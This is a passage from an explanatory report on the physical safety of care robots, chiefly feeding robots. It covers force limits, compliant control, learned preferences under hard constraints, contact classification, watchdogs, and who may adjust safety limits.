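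Spinal cord injury can remove all pain below the level of the injury. When Lucas and colleagues applied a numbing cream in their experiment with metal squares, the average force at which the largest square began to hurt just above the elbow rose from 32 to 77 N. The cream numbs only the top millimetre or two of skin. A complete spinal cord injury also removes deeper pain, so the person may not object at any force, even though their tissue is no tougher than before.

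The industrial limits still work for someone who can't feel the contact, since they are based on other people's pain. But that person can't act as a backup to the software. A worker who feels an arm pressing too hard shouts, pulls away or hits a button, regardless of what the software has calculated. A care recipient who can't feel their leg may learn about the injury only when a caregiver sees it. If the person has a high enough spinal injury, harm they can't feel may also trigger a dangerous rise in blood pressure, with a pounding headache or sweating as the first sign.

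Lost sensation matters most when contact lasts a long time. The standard has one set of limits for brief impacts and another for everything longer, so the same limit applies to two seconds and two hours of contact. But pressure injuries develop at very low pressures. Textbooks traditionally put the pressure that begins to close the skin's smallest blood vessels at 32 millimetres of mercury, or about 0.4 N/cm². The real value varies considerably between people and parts of the body, but the forearm limit of 180 N/cm² is more than 400 times the textbook figure, and even the gentle washing pad's 1.25 N/cm² is about three times as high. The pad does no harm as it passes over a heel, but it could start a wound if the robot stalled and left it pressing there for hours.

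A care robot can therefore use the industrial limits as maximums, but it should stay well below them. It needs lower force and pressure limits set for the person it is helping, and additional limits on shear, joint angle and time.

### An arm that gives way

The software for an industrial arm usually gives it a position to reach, and the motors push as hard as necessary to get it there. This works badly when the robot misjudges where a person is. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordering an arm to a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces.

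Compliant control makes the arm behave as though a spring connected it to its target. In the simplest case, once everything is still, the force is the stiffness of this virtual spring multiplied by the distance between where the arm is and where it is trying to be:

F = K × position error

If a camera misjudges the position of someone's shoulder by 2 cm, the robot may try to move a washcloth to a point 2 cm beneath the skin. The cloth then presses with 4 N if the stiffness is 200 N/m and 40 N if it is 2,000 N/m.

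Two common methods create the effect. In impedance control, the robot measures how far it is from its target and sets its motors to push with the corresponding force. In admittance control, it measures the force at a sensor and calculates how far to move in response. Admittance control suits arms with stiff gears that a person couldn't easily push, but it depends on the sensor detecting the contact.

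A soft arm sags more under load. At a stiffness of 200 N/m, an extra 2 N, such as a full cup in place of an empty one, lowers the arm by 1 cm unless the software compensates for the weight. A soft arm may also fail to pull a tight sleeve over an elbow. Designers can vary the stiffness during a task, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) links this kind of control to the standard's limits.

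Low stiffness also doesn't cap the force, because the gap between the target position and the robot's hand can grow. If a sleeve catches on a thumb and the target keeps moving until it is 20 cm ahead of the robot's hand, the soft arm will pull with 40 N, just as the stiff one did after 2 cm. The software therefore needs to keep the target from getting too far ahead. A virtual spring doesn't make the arm lighter either, so a fast collision still delivers the energy of the arm's moving mass.

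One way to control that energy is a "virtual energy tank", a store of energy tracked in software. Each movement that adds energy to the robot draws on the tank, and when the tank is empty the motors can't add any more. Zanella and colleagues warn that this protects people only if the tank holds little energy. Engineers often use such tanks to prove that a robot will remain stable, but the proof still holds when the tank is full enough to allow a violent movement. Zanella and colleagues add that a robot should limit how quickly it releases energy, since even a modest amount released all at once can cause a sudden, dangerous movement.

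### Padding, sensors and stop buttons

Soft materials work even when the software fails. Padding spreads the load over a larger area, and a silicone spoon bends more easily than a gum. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area can double the permitted speed, but only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. On the forearm, the 160 N force limit becomes the stricter one once the contact area exceeds about 0.9 square centimetres. DGUV explains that a broad, soft push can overload deep tissue while the pressure on the skin stays low. Padding also doesn't prevent overbending, and a soft surface that grips the skin may make shear worse.

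A robot can also be too weak to do much harm. ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for the robot itself, has a new "Class I" for arms with no more than 10 kg of moving parts, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 N. The arm has to meet these limits without help from its safety software. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, 50 N is below the pain threshold at every point on the body that the Mainz researchers tested. In the newer experiment with metal squares, however, 20 N through the smallest square was enough to hurt. A collision could also exceed 50 N, since by the spring formula a 10 kg arm at full speed would hit a head on a headrest with about 150 N, more than twice the limit for the face.

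A robot with a force threshold stops or retreats when a sensor reading gets too high. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting how fast the force rises as well as its size, and setting different limits for different parts of the body. A separate limit on sideways force would help protect fragile skin. But a wrist sensor measures only the force on parts of the robot beyond the wrist. If the robot's elbow pins someone's arm to the bed while its hand holds a cup, the sensor may register nothing unusual. It also measures total force, so it can't distinguish 5 N spread across a pad from 5 N on a fork tine.

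Touch-sensitive skin along the whole arm detects contact in places that a wrist sensor misses. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested collisions between an obstacle and a robot's hand, lower arm and upper arm at four levels of skin sensitivity. Choosing the sensitivity is a compromise in any such system, because very sensitive skin will stop the robot whenever a blanket brushes against it, while less sensitive skin reacts later.

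Even a short delay in reacting to a collision matters. If an arm touches a cheek at 5 centimetres per second and takes a tenth of a second to react, it will travel another 5 millimetres. An arm with a stiffness of 200 N/m would add only 1 N over that distance. A rigid arm would press the full 5 millimetres into the face with a force of 375 N, by the standard's stiffness figure, unless its motors reached their limit first. Collision detection therefore works much better on an arm that is already soft.

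Tests of the skin compared two responses to contact, stopping and moving away. Moving away usually frees the person in a factory, but in care it can do harm, for example if the robot's fork is between someone's teeth or its gripper is holding a sleeve with an arm inside. Stopping is no better if it leaves the robot's arm pressing on somebody.

An emergency stop has the same weakness, and someone must also notice the danger and reach the button. DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. That works for a worker who can then push the arm aside. Someone with paralysed arms would need the robot to let go by itself, or a caregiver close enough to help. Once the brakes are released, an arm without motor power may also drop onto the person below it.

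## When preferences and safety limits meet

A robot that has learned what someone likes, and knows how hard it may press, still needs a rule for combining the two. The usual one is to throw out every movement that would break a safety limit, then pick the movement with the highest learned reward from what is left:

choose x to maximize R(x), subject to g(x) ≤ limit

Here x is a possible movement, R(x) is its score on the reward function, and g(x) is the quantity the limit restricts, such as the highest force the spoon could put on a lip. If there are several limits, a movement has to meet all of them. A dressing robot can apply the same rule to how hard it pulls on a sleeve.

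### Why a penalty is not a limit

Engineers often account for danger in the reward instead, by subtracting points for it. This is convenient because the robot then has a single number to maximize.

Suppose a robot can deliver a spoon at three speeds, and a spoon that hits the lip presses with 2 N of force for every centimetre per second of speed. The penalty for this force is 0.1 points per newton. Two people both like faster delivery, but each extra centimetre per second earns 0.1 points for one and 0.3 for the other.

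| Speed | Force if the spoon hits the lip | Score, mild preference | Score, strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm/s | 4 N | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 cm/s | 10 N | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 cm/s | 20 N | −1.0 | 1.0 |

If the maximum safe force is 10 N, the penalty selects the wrong speed for both people. The person with the mild preference gets the slowest delivery, which is slower than safety requires, and the person with the strong preference gets twice the safe force. A limit of 10 N would give both of them 5 cm/s. Doubling the penalty would give the person with the strong preference the slowest delivery too. At 0.15 points per newton, all three speeds score zero for that person, and no penalty of this kind singles out the middle speed.

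Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem in training neural networks. They required a simple classifier to keep an average probability at 70% or more, and tried 20 sizes of penalty. None came within a percentage point of the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. They then tested a method that adjusts the penalty during training until the model meets the requirement, and it succeeded with 15 of 20 settings. They also point out that weakening a penalty can pass for routine tuning. Raising a force limit from 10 to 20 N is easier to notice and question.

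A penalty that applies only above the limit works better, but it has to be larger than any number of points a preference could add. If exceeding 10 N carried a flat 5-point penalty, a preference worth more than 1 point per centimetre per second would still outweigh it. Preference weights are estimates, and a few misread answers could push one that high.

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for things that are actual preferences. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks, takes this approach by rewarding the robot for using the force and speed a person likes. These rewards and a penalty for repeated poking together account for 40% to 50% of the maximum reward at each step. This is a reasonable way to represent how firmly someone wants their arm scratched, but the robot still needs a maximum force, because it could press too hard and make up the lost reward elsewhere.

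One drawback of limits is that the best-scoring movement often lies right at the limit. In the spoon example, even a person who only slightly likes speed gets the fastest delivery allowed. Engineers therefore have to choose limits that are safe to reach at every mouthful.

Some researchers try to learn the safety limits themselves from people's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests this on simulated robots, driving and language models. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) assumes that each choice reflects an unknown mixture of aims, which suits care, where preferences and safety needs are easy to confuse. A care robot could reasonably use such methods to tighten a limit, but it shouldn't loosen one because someone's choices suggest they wouldn't mind.

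### Learning within what the limits leave open

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns preferences only among options that are already acceptable. When someone asks for a bite, the software lists the decisions it must make, such as where to put the plate, how to bend the arm, which sauce to use and what signal to wait for. It also lists conditions that the decisions must meet together. For example, the arm must be able to reach the food without hitting anything. Many combinations of decisions usually meet these conditions.

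The robot adds each learned preference as a further condition on top of its safety limits. A preference can only rule out movements, so even a completely wrong one can't make a forbidden movement acceptable.

Every preference has an adjustable part. For sauces, it is a written summary of what the person likes, kept by a language model. For blocked views, it is a number from 0 to 1 for how much obstruction the person will tolerate. If they don't mind an arm position that scores 0.2 but object to one that scores 0.5, their threshold lies between the two. The robot learns this threshold rather than a particular plate position, so it can apply the threshold at another table. In a demonstration with one participant, the robot moved the plate to keep its arm out of their view. When the researchers added a drink, it rearranged both the plate and the drink.

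The team also ran three simulations, ten times each, in which a robot cooked, dusted or handed books to someone in bed. The method satisfied the simulated users better and learned faster than four simpler methods. In the book task, one of the simpler methods, which always acted on its current best guess, settled on the first book and handover position that worked and learned little else.

In a web study, 60 people aged 19 to 68 looked at five imaginary meals. Before each meal, they compared a learning robot's choices with those of a robot that didn't learn, then gave feedback. They significantly preferred the learning robot at every meal after the first. Their tastes varied widely, with 29 different sequences of sauce choices. This is good evidence that a few answers can predict choices like these. The study provides little evidence about touch, because nobody ate anything, only 13 participants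 had ever been fed as adults, and the choices didn't include how much force a utensil should use or how deep it should go.

Sometimes no option meets both the basic conditions and the person's preferences. Silver and colleagues created this problem in the cooking simulation by making ingredients scarce. A robot that insisted on the user's preferences served a meal in only 31% of tasks. One that dropped them when necessary always served a meal, but met the preferences 21% of the time. They suggest that the robot should tell the person and let them decide, which is surely right when it is feeding a real person. Someone might accept a robot arm in front of the television if the alternative is no dinner. But their robot dropped all the learned preferences at once, even though it may have needed to drop only one.

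The researchers acknowledge that pass-or-fail conditions also can't express "as fast as is safe". The robot's safety depends on how well its engineers wrote those conditions.

### Limits that depend on the room

Engineers can't foresee every room. A knife in the gripper matters much more when someone is standing next to it, and a wet sponge is dangerous near a plugged-in appliance. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, describe a system called E²-CARE that works out some of its rules from the surroundings:

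1. Cameras build a three-dimensional map of the objects, the people and the robot's own parts, including any tool it is holding.
2. A language model receives the relevant part of the map, the task and the person's preferences. It writes rules in a fixed format, each of which restricts a distance, region, angle or speed. If someone is watching television while they eat, a rule keeps the arm out of the space between them and the screen.
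3. A filter checks each movement command against the rules and changes it as little as possible.

The rules come in two kinds. Engineers set the hard rules in advance, such as a minimum distance of 10 cm between a person and a robot with a knife. The filter enforces that minimum by lowering the robot's maximum approach speed as the gap closes. For instance, it might allow 20 cm/s at 30 cm, 5 cm/s at 15 cm, and no approach at 10 cm.

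The rules from the language model are soft, so the filter can break them at a cost. It looks for the command that minimizes:

(change to the command)² + (amount by which the command breaks the soft rule)²

Suppose the robot's feeding skill calls for 15 cm/s and a soft rule allows 5 cm/s. The robot minimizes the sum of the squared deviations from the two speeds. That sum is 10² = 100 if it obeys the rule and 5² + 5² = 50 if it moves at 10 cm/s. It therefore moves at 10 cm/s, although it could have obeyed, because a soft rule only adds a penalty for breaking it. This hardly matters if the rule is not to block the television, but the rules that the model infers from the room also seem to include keeping a blade turned away from people.

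Making every inferred rule hard would cause a different problem. Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier system that did this, and it often stopped because of rules its language model had made up. As a compromise, a person could check the inferred rules and decide which ones should be hard.

Even with a perfect map, the model missed 5% to 11% of the rules that human annotators considered necessary. The tests covered 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds. The robot obeyed all its rules 96% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 66% of the time during a bed bath.

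The user study had five participants per scenario, aged 20 to 26. They ate in company with two robot arms, a Kinova and a Franka, and also prepared food alongside the Kinova. At the shared meals, they rated the system significantly higher for perceived safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction than a version without the rules. The researchers did not make this comparison for food preparation because they considered the version without rules too dangerous around sharp tools. The study was far too small to show whether the robot's adjustments prevent injuries.

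Feeding also requires the robot to touch the person, which a minimum distance would forbid. For contact, the system therefore switches to compliant control and stops if the force gets too high. This switch needs particular care because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a mathematical guarantee that holds in free movement often fails when contact begins.

### When a limit gets in the way

Henry Evans, one of the people with motor impairments who tried Park and colleagues' yogurt-feeding robot, wanted it to feed faster. A designer given such a request should first find out which parts of the motion take the most time. If a spoon travels 35 cm at 10 cm/s and then the last 5 cm, near the face, at 5 cm/s, the trip takes 4.5 seconds. Doubling the speed of the long stretch saves 1.75 seconds, while doubling it near the face saves only half a second and makes a collision there much worse.

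Better hardware can also let the robot move faster without increasing the force of a collision. By the spring formula for collisions, halving the contact stiffness, perhaps with a softer spoon, allows about 41% more speed at the same force limit.

Sometimes the safety limit is wrong for the person. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) describes a robot that fed 11 able-bodied people and stopped whenever the force exceeded 3 N. That was sensible in a trial, but someone whose jaw clamps shut by reflex might exceed 3 N at every bite and never get a meal. There may be room to raise the limit, since 3 N is well below the published pain limits, although those don't cover the inside of the mouth. Engineers can set an outer limit based on evidence about injury, which no one can change in use, and a lower default that a clinician can adjust. FEAST had a similar default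 for the smallest allowed distance from the face, which an experimenter could reduce.

A robot is also useless to people whom its safety rules exclude. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026), in *Relational autonomy with robots*, describe a trial at a Barcelona hospital where about half the patients need help with eating. Nine patients ate 45 snacks from a modified Obi feeding robot, whose spoon was attached by a magnet so that it would come off in a collision. Nobody coughed, vomited or inhaled food. However, the trial excluded people with dementia, delirium or "dysphasia". Dysphasia is a language disorder, but the researchers may have meant dysphagia, which is difficulty swallowing. If so, the trial did not test the robot's safety for the patients most likely to choke.

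A wrongly learned preference can do harm even when the robot stays within its speed and force limits. Suppose a robot infers from a few impatient answers that someone wants the next bite straight away. The arm moves at a permitted speed and presses on nothing, but the person hasn't swallowed yet. Preventing this also requires limits on bite size and the time between bites, for example, which a speech and language therapist can set for the individual. The robot should also withhold the next bite if the person coughs, whatever preferences it has learned.

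Distress is harder to measure. In *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), seven of ten people who ate with a feeding robot said they felt safe. One had at first expected it to stab them in the face. Another found it "very concerning" that the fork rested at eye level, and suggested pointing it downwards. People who can't speak can't make such suggestions, so their robot should change its settings slowly and make it easy to restore the previous day's.

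### Who may change a limit

One argument for fixed limits is that a limit protects someone from a misheard request, a badly learned preference or a hurried caregiver only if none of these can change it. Another is that people find it hard to judge the risk they would accept by loosening a limit, since hardly anyone knows what a force of 20 N on the lip feels like.

Human care gives people more freedom than this. In the UK, someone with capacity, the ability to understand and make a particular decision, may go on eating even if they are likely to choke. The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists' *Eating and drinking with acknowledged risks* (2021) explains how clinicians should support that decision. They should assess the person's swallowing, make sure the person understands the danger, and reduce it where they can, for example by improving the person's posture or changing the texture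 of the food. They should then record the plan and review it. Under the guidance, a person may choose something that "appears to others to be unwise".

RCSLT's *EDAR FAQ 2024* (2024) notes that the alternatives to eating and drinking with acknowledged risks, including artificial nutrition, also carry risks. Likewise, if a strict safety limit makes a feeding robot unusable, the person may end up with a feeding tube or be fed by a rushed aide, with no sensor to measure the force applied.

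Piper (2025), in *Risk as a Right*, argues that over-protection denies disabled people the chance to take risks and learn from them. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for cases where a robot does something meant to benefit a user who doesn't want it or doesn't know its purpose. A force limit would fit this description if a competent adult asked to change it and couldn't. But Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, as can happen in dementia, so a limit that fits the description isn't necessarily wrong.

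What a person gains by taking a risk matters. Someone with a swallowing problem can't enjoy toast without risk, so the right to take risks is a strong argument for letting people adjust the texture of their food or the pace of a meal. It is a weaker argument for raising the permitted force of a collision, unless the person can't use the robot otherwise. Accepting a harder knock on the lip only makes the meal slightly shorter, which better engineering could have done anyway.

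Vallès-Peris and colleagues question whether autonomy consists of making such choices alone. Their patients had little say. At first they could eat only fat-free yogurt, because custard ran off the spoon, and they often waited 20 minutes while an engineer adjusted the arm in a crowded room. They still said the robot supported their autonomy. The researchers conclude that for people who need help with nearly everything, autonomy depends on a network of people and devices they can trust.

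That is a good reason for the care recipient, a clinician and perhaps a relative to agree on a limit together, but it does little to justify offering people fewer choices, because patients may be polite about a robot that the staff are excited about. One patient told the interviewer that they didn't like it, but when asked again said they had "liked everything".

The procedure for risky eating would work well for robots too. The person could ask for a different limit within the outer bounds, a clinician would assess the danger with them, and together they would record the decision and a review date. A robot should never change a limit based on what it has inferred from comparisons or pushes.

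### What a robot may try on a person

A robot learns most by trying things whose results it can't predict, which is risky when it is touching someone. Safe exploration means learning without causing harm. One approach Zhang and colleagues describe is a shield, software that predicts where an action will lead and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Its predictions depend on an accurate model, and a robot helping someone for the first time doesn't have an accurate model of, for example, their stiff shoulder.

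Silver and colleagues let their robot explore only among options that meet the basic conditions. While exploring, it ignores the preferences it has learned and picks the option where it is least sure how the person will respond. With sauces, the worst result is an unwanted dip of ketchup. However, the book simulation treated the person's reach in the same way, so the robot learned how far they could stretch partly by offering books that might be out of reach. A failed handover is harmless, but a dressing robot that searched for the limit of a person's shoulder movement this way would find it by hurting them, so it should rely on a therapist's measurement instead.

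When the robot has to experiment with touch, it should start gently, announce each attempt and take small steps. This slows learning. Suppose a spoon is comfortable 10 mm inside the lips and might be comfortable at up to 30 mm. Trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time would find the person's maximum to within 2 mm in four attempts, but the first jump, to 20 mm, could make them gag. Steps of 2 mm could take ten attempts, but each would be much less risky.

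How sure the robot should be before it acts depends on how bad a mistake would be. If stopping to ask causes 1 point of annoyance and bringing the spoon too early causes 20, the robot should go ahead only when it is more than 95% sure that the person is ready. If an early spoonful could make the person choke, and this counts as 1,000 points, the robot needs to be more than 99.9% sure.

How the robot should respond when it is unsure also depends on the stage of the delivery. Before the arm moves, the robot can ask. In the in-mouth feeding trial, the robot similarly paused for a researcher's approval before each approach. Once the spoon is on its way, it is too late to ask, but slowing down gives the person time to turn away and makes any collision gentler. If the robot becomes unsure while touching someone, it should stop pushing at once and let the arm give way.

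All this assumes that the robot can estimate its own uncertainty. Silver and colleagues found that their language model often assigned extremely high probabilities to its predictions, even when they were wrong. They got a more useful measure by prompting it to rate from 0 to 10 how much the person would like something. Cameras and swallowing detectors can also give wrong results with high confidence.

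## Feeding: bringing food to and into the mouth

Whether a feeding robot should stop in front of the lips or put food inside the mouth depends first on whether the person can lean forward. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) worked with 13 people who need help with eating, nine of whom couldn't lean forward to take food from a fork. The other four tried both methods. A man with a spinal cord injury preferred inside-mouth transfer because it "requires no movement of the neck". A woman with cerebral palsy preferred to take the food herself so she could position it in her mouth as she liked. The other two had preferences that depended on how they felt, and one said he might want the food placed inside his mouth when his neck hurt.

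A robot therefore needs both methods and an easy way to switch between them. FEAST stops outside the mouth by default and goes inside when the person asks.

People who need food placed inside their mouths are often the hardest to feed. Two of the 13 had spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that can limit how wide the mouth opens. Another could bite only with the left molars and gagged if a utensil pressed on the tongue. Three had spasms that could start without warning.

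### Planning the approach

Robots have put food inside people's mouths for some years. The PR2 robot that Park and colleagues described in 2019 delivered food about 2,000 times to nine able-bodied people, with five utensils and six types of food. Nine people with motor impairments also tried it, and it fed Henry Evans at home 70 times over three days without an anomaly.

The best path to the mouth depends on how the food sits on the fork. A path that suits a strawberry may push a baby carrot into the corner of the mouth if the carrot lies crosswise. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner that works out a path for each piece. It models the mouth as an oval tube and finds final positions in which the food fits without touching the sides. It then searches for paths to several of these positions, using measures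 of efficiency and comfort to guide the search.

The first cost is discomfort. For points on the food, the fork and the arm, the planner calculates roughly this:

discomfort = 1 − exp(−α × (distance from the mouth's axis / distance from the face)²)

The mouth's axis is a line straight out of the mouth, and α sets how quickly discomfort rises. Since only the ratio of the distance from the axis to the distance from the face matters, the comfortable region is a cone that narrows towards the lips. If α were 10, a part of the arm 5 cm off the axis would have a discomfort score of 0.24 at 30 cm from the face and 0.92 at 10 cm. The full formula also gives anything above the mouth a higher score than anything the same distance below it, because people dislike having their view blocked.

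The second cost, which the researchers call efficiency, is the cube root of the share of the food left outside the mouth. Leaving half the carrot outside gives a cost of 0.79, and leaving an eighth gives 0.5. The two costs can conflict, because the position that gets the most carrot into the mouth may bring the arm close to the eyes. The planner adds the two costs using fixed weights, though a robot could instead learn the weights for each person.

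Six non-disabled people ate carrots that the researchers had fixed to the fork at four different angles. They rated the combined planner significantly better for comfort and ease than a robot that always used the same final position. They tended to move back when the arm came from above and lean in when it came from below. The study is too small to support firm conclusions, but participants in later trials also complained about forks at eye level.

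The same Stanford group then studied what happens once the fork is in the mouth. The robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* has a motorized wrist that tilts and twirls the fork, so the rest of the arm moves less. The robot raises the fork from below in an arc, moves it 18 mm into the mouth and waits for a bite, which it detects as a force of 0.3 N. If it detects no bite within 1.5 seconds, it withdraws the fork, so a person can refuse the food by not biting.

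This robot changes how readily its arm yields during the transfer. As the fork enters the mouth, the arm yields easily in every direction, so the person can nudge the fork to a comfortable spot. As the fork leaves, the arm resists force along the line of exit, because otherwise the person's bite would hold the fork in place, but it still yields to pushes from the side.

Eleven able-bodied people compared this robot with three other robot settings and with a human feeder:

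| Method | Successful transfers out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Human feeder | 66 |
| Robot stops outside the mouth | 65 |
| Inside the mouth, yields little throughout | 63 |
| Inside the mouth, yielding changes on the way out | 62 |
| Inside the mouth, yields a lot throughout | 59 |

The success rates don't favor the changing version over the stiffer one, so the reason to choose it is that people generally ranked it the safest and most comfortable of the three inside-mouth versions. Hard foods were an exception, because people found it difficult to pull them off a fork that gave way. People liked outside-mouth transfer about as much overall, but all of them could lean forward, so this may not hold for people who can't.

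The system's face detector stopped working at close range, so the robot located the mouth once and the person had to keep still for the ten-second approach. This was a serious limitation for people with spasms.

### Following a mouth that moves

The robot in *Feel the Bite* keeps tracking the mouth all the way in. This is difficult because the utensil hides the mouth from the camera just when accuracy matters most. The Cornell team's solution has three steps:

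1. Two cameras on the robot's wrist, one above the utensil and one below, photograph the face.
2. A neural network combines the pictures into a three-dimensional model of that person's head, including how far the jaw is open.
3. The software fits this model to distance measurements from the whole head and calculates where the mouth must be, even if the measurements around the mouth itself are poor.

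The software repeats these steps 5 to 10 times a second. To train the network, the team photographed people with no utensil in the way and used an existing program to map their faces. They then added forks and spoons to the same pictures and trained the network to produce the original map despite the utensils. Its typical error was 3.7 mm on two people whose pictures it hadn't trained on, compared with 4.7 mm for the existing program. The methods from two earlier feeding robots were off by 83 mm or more, but those robots located the mouth before the utensil got close to it.

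Fifteen people without impairments tested the tracking while strapped into a wheelchair. As the fork approached, they turned to another person, started talking or jerked forward to imitate a spasm. The tracking robot followed the turning head, paused while the person spoke, and backed away from the jerk. A robot that had located the mouth only once often missed the turned head, and it kept approaching while the person talked or jerked forward. Participants rated the tracking robot higher in all three situations.

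### Telling a bite from a spasm

Once the utensil touches the mouth, the robot has to work out what kind of contact it is. Jenamani and colleagues distinguish four:

| Contact | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental touch | A small aiming error on the way in | Continue gently towards the target |
| Tongue movement | The person steers the utensil to where they want it | Give way, and remember the new position |
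| Spasm | The head jerks while the utensil is in the mouth | Give way, then return to the previous position |
| Bite | The person takes the food | Withdraw |

The arm switches between two forms of compliant control. In one, it moves softly towards a target, which suits incidental touches and withdrawal. In the other, it moves to reduce the force on the utensil, so a tongue or a jerking head can easily push it.

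The robot's arm must give way to both a tongue movement and a spasm, but only the tongue movement shows a preference. If the robot confuses the two, it may put the next bite where a spasm left the fork. The same problem arises when a robot learns from pushes on its arm.

To train the software to tell the difference, six people without mobility limitations produced 3,072 contacts, such as bites with the teeth, bites with the lips and pretended spasms. The software uses force and camera data from the first tenth of a second of each contact. On a new person, it reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Force data alone gave 0.83, and camera data alone gave 0.65.

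The score fell to 0.72 in a later study with 14 people, whose movements were less controlled. Retraining on about ten examples of each type of contact from the person raised it to 0.77, which still means a lot of mistakes for something inside a mouth. If the robot mistook a spasm for a bite, it would start withdrawing its arm while the head was still jerking. Mistaking a tongue movement for a spasm would only put the next bite in the wrong place.

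Those 14 people also compared four versions of the robot, ranging from one that treated any contact as a bite to one that responded differently to each of the four kinds of contact. They preferred the version that distinguished all four, and its arm pressed less hard during pretended spasms than that of a version that kept pursuing its target. The researchers gave the robot the correct type of contact each time, so the ratings support the choice of responses but don't show how often the software would pick the right one.

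The robot then fed all 13 care recipients melon from a fork and yogurt from a spoon, and they generally rated it safe and comfortable. One participant had severe spasticity in her tongue and a reflex that made her bite down. "When she moved her mouth, it moved with her," her parents said. Others found the spoon too big, or the arm too fast or too slow. The sessions were too short to reveal rare accidents. A reflex bite isn't one of the four types of contact, and if the robot classifies it as an ordinary bite, it will try to pull the utensil out through clenched teeth.

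### Protection that doesn't depend on recognizing the problem

To keep a misread contact from injuring anyone, FEAST has several protections that work without identifying the cause of the contact. The simplest is a fork holder with a deliberate weak point. Too much force snaps the utensil in two, leaving only the fork tip in the mouth. This works even if the software crashes or the power fails. However, the person may not be able to take the loose tip out, so a helper still needs to be nearby.

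As another protection, at the start of a meal the software defines a zone where the person's head can be, based on how far they can move it. If the camera picks up a caregiver's face behind the person, the position falls outside the zone and the robot goes into a safe state instead of aiming for the caregiver's mouth. The software applies a similar zone to the plate and the drink.

Jenamani and colleagues also compare the forces in the arm's joints with those expected if the arm were moving freely. A large difference means the arm has hit something. FEAST uses this check only when the arm is not under compliant control. During inside-mouth transfer, the arm's compliance and the breakaway fork protect the person instead.

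A watchdog, a program that monitors the other parts of the system, puts the robot into a safe state if a sensor or stop button fails. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a watchdog that runs 60 times a second for ADA, the University of Washington's arm. The arm stops if it receives no "all clear" message for half a second, so it also stops if the watchdog crashes. But an arm moving at 5 cm per second covers 2.5 cm in that half-second, so the watchdog can't replace a force limit. ADA stops at 1 N when approaching the face and at 4 N during most other movements. It allows about 50 N when picking up food, because piercing a carrot takes far more force than the fork should ever apply to a face.

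FEAST has two emergency stop buttons, one for the person eating and one for an experimenter. In everyday use, a caregiver would have to take over the second button.

### When to offer the next bite

People don't want a robot to offer them a bite when they are mid-sentence, even if it does so gently. *Human-Robot Commensality* describes an attempt to learn good timing from people who feed themselves. The researchers filmed 30 groups of three people eating together. They treated 6,811 moments when someone lifted food as examples of wanting a bite, and 2,486 clips from between bites as examples of not wanting one. They then trained a neural network to tell the two apart using the previous six seconds of gaze, speech and posture, the number of bites so far, and the time since the last bite.

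The network was right 82% of the time, but a program that always predicted "feed" would have been right 72% of the time. Because someone with a high spinal injury would move differently from these diners, the researchers trained a version for the robot that did not use the user's gaze, speech or posture. It relied on the two companions and the record of the user's own bites. This version scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for the full version.

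In each of ten new groups, one non-disabled person sat still in a wheelchair while a robot fed them fruit. Diners preferred the learned timing to a fixed wait of 44.5 seconds and to a robot that waited for an open mouth. But when they rated each method separately, the learned timing did not score significantly better than waiting for an open mouth. Before every bite, the open-mouth robot told the user to look at it and open their mouth. Diners found this distracting, so a silent version might have done better.

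The network learned how young adults at one university eat on average, not what a particular person prefers. It could still be a starting point for adjusting to each person. If someone often keeps their mouth shut when the fork arrives, the robot could wait longer next time.

Some people forget that they are in the middle of a meal. *NYAM* (Barrué, Suárez and colleagues, 2024) reports on the modified Obi that fed nine patients in a Barcelona hospital. Three patients used a button. For three others, the robot waited until they looked at it and opened their mouth. For the last three, it also tried to regain their attention, first by speaking, then by speaking and moving from side to side, and finally by announcing that it would come closer. Of the 261 spoonfuls these three patients received, 57 needed a prompt, and one patient accounted for 39 of those. The other two seldom needed more than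 a spoken reminder.

Moving the spoon closer is harder to justify. A patient who has looked away may have forgotten the meal, but may also be full or still trying to swallow.

### Choking and aspiration

Choking happens when food blocks the airway. In aspiration, food, drink or saliva goes down the windpipe towards the lungs, where it can cause pneumonia. A robot can contribute to either without exceeding a force limit, because the danger depends on what is in the mouth and how fast it arrives. Stroke, ALS and multiple sclerosis often weaken swallowing as well as the arms, so many people who could use a feeding robot are at risk.

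Some reasonable design goals are dangerous for people who swallow poorly. Belkhale and colleagues' planner is designed to get as much food into the mouth as it comfortably can, and they tested it with carrots, which are firm and can block an airway. For these users, the planner should instead find the most comfortable path within a clinician's limit on bite size. The direction of approach may also matter medically, because a fork that arrives from above can make people tip their heads back, which makes it easier for food to enter the airway.

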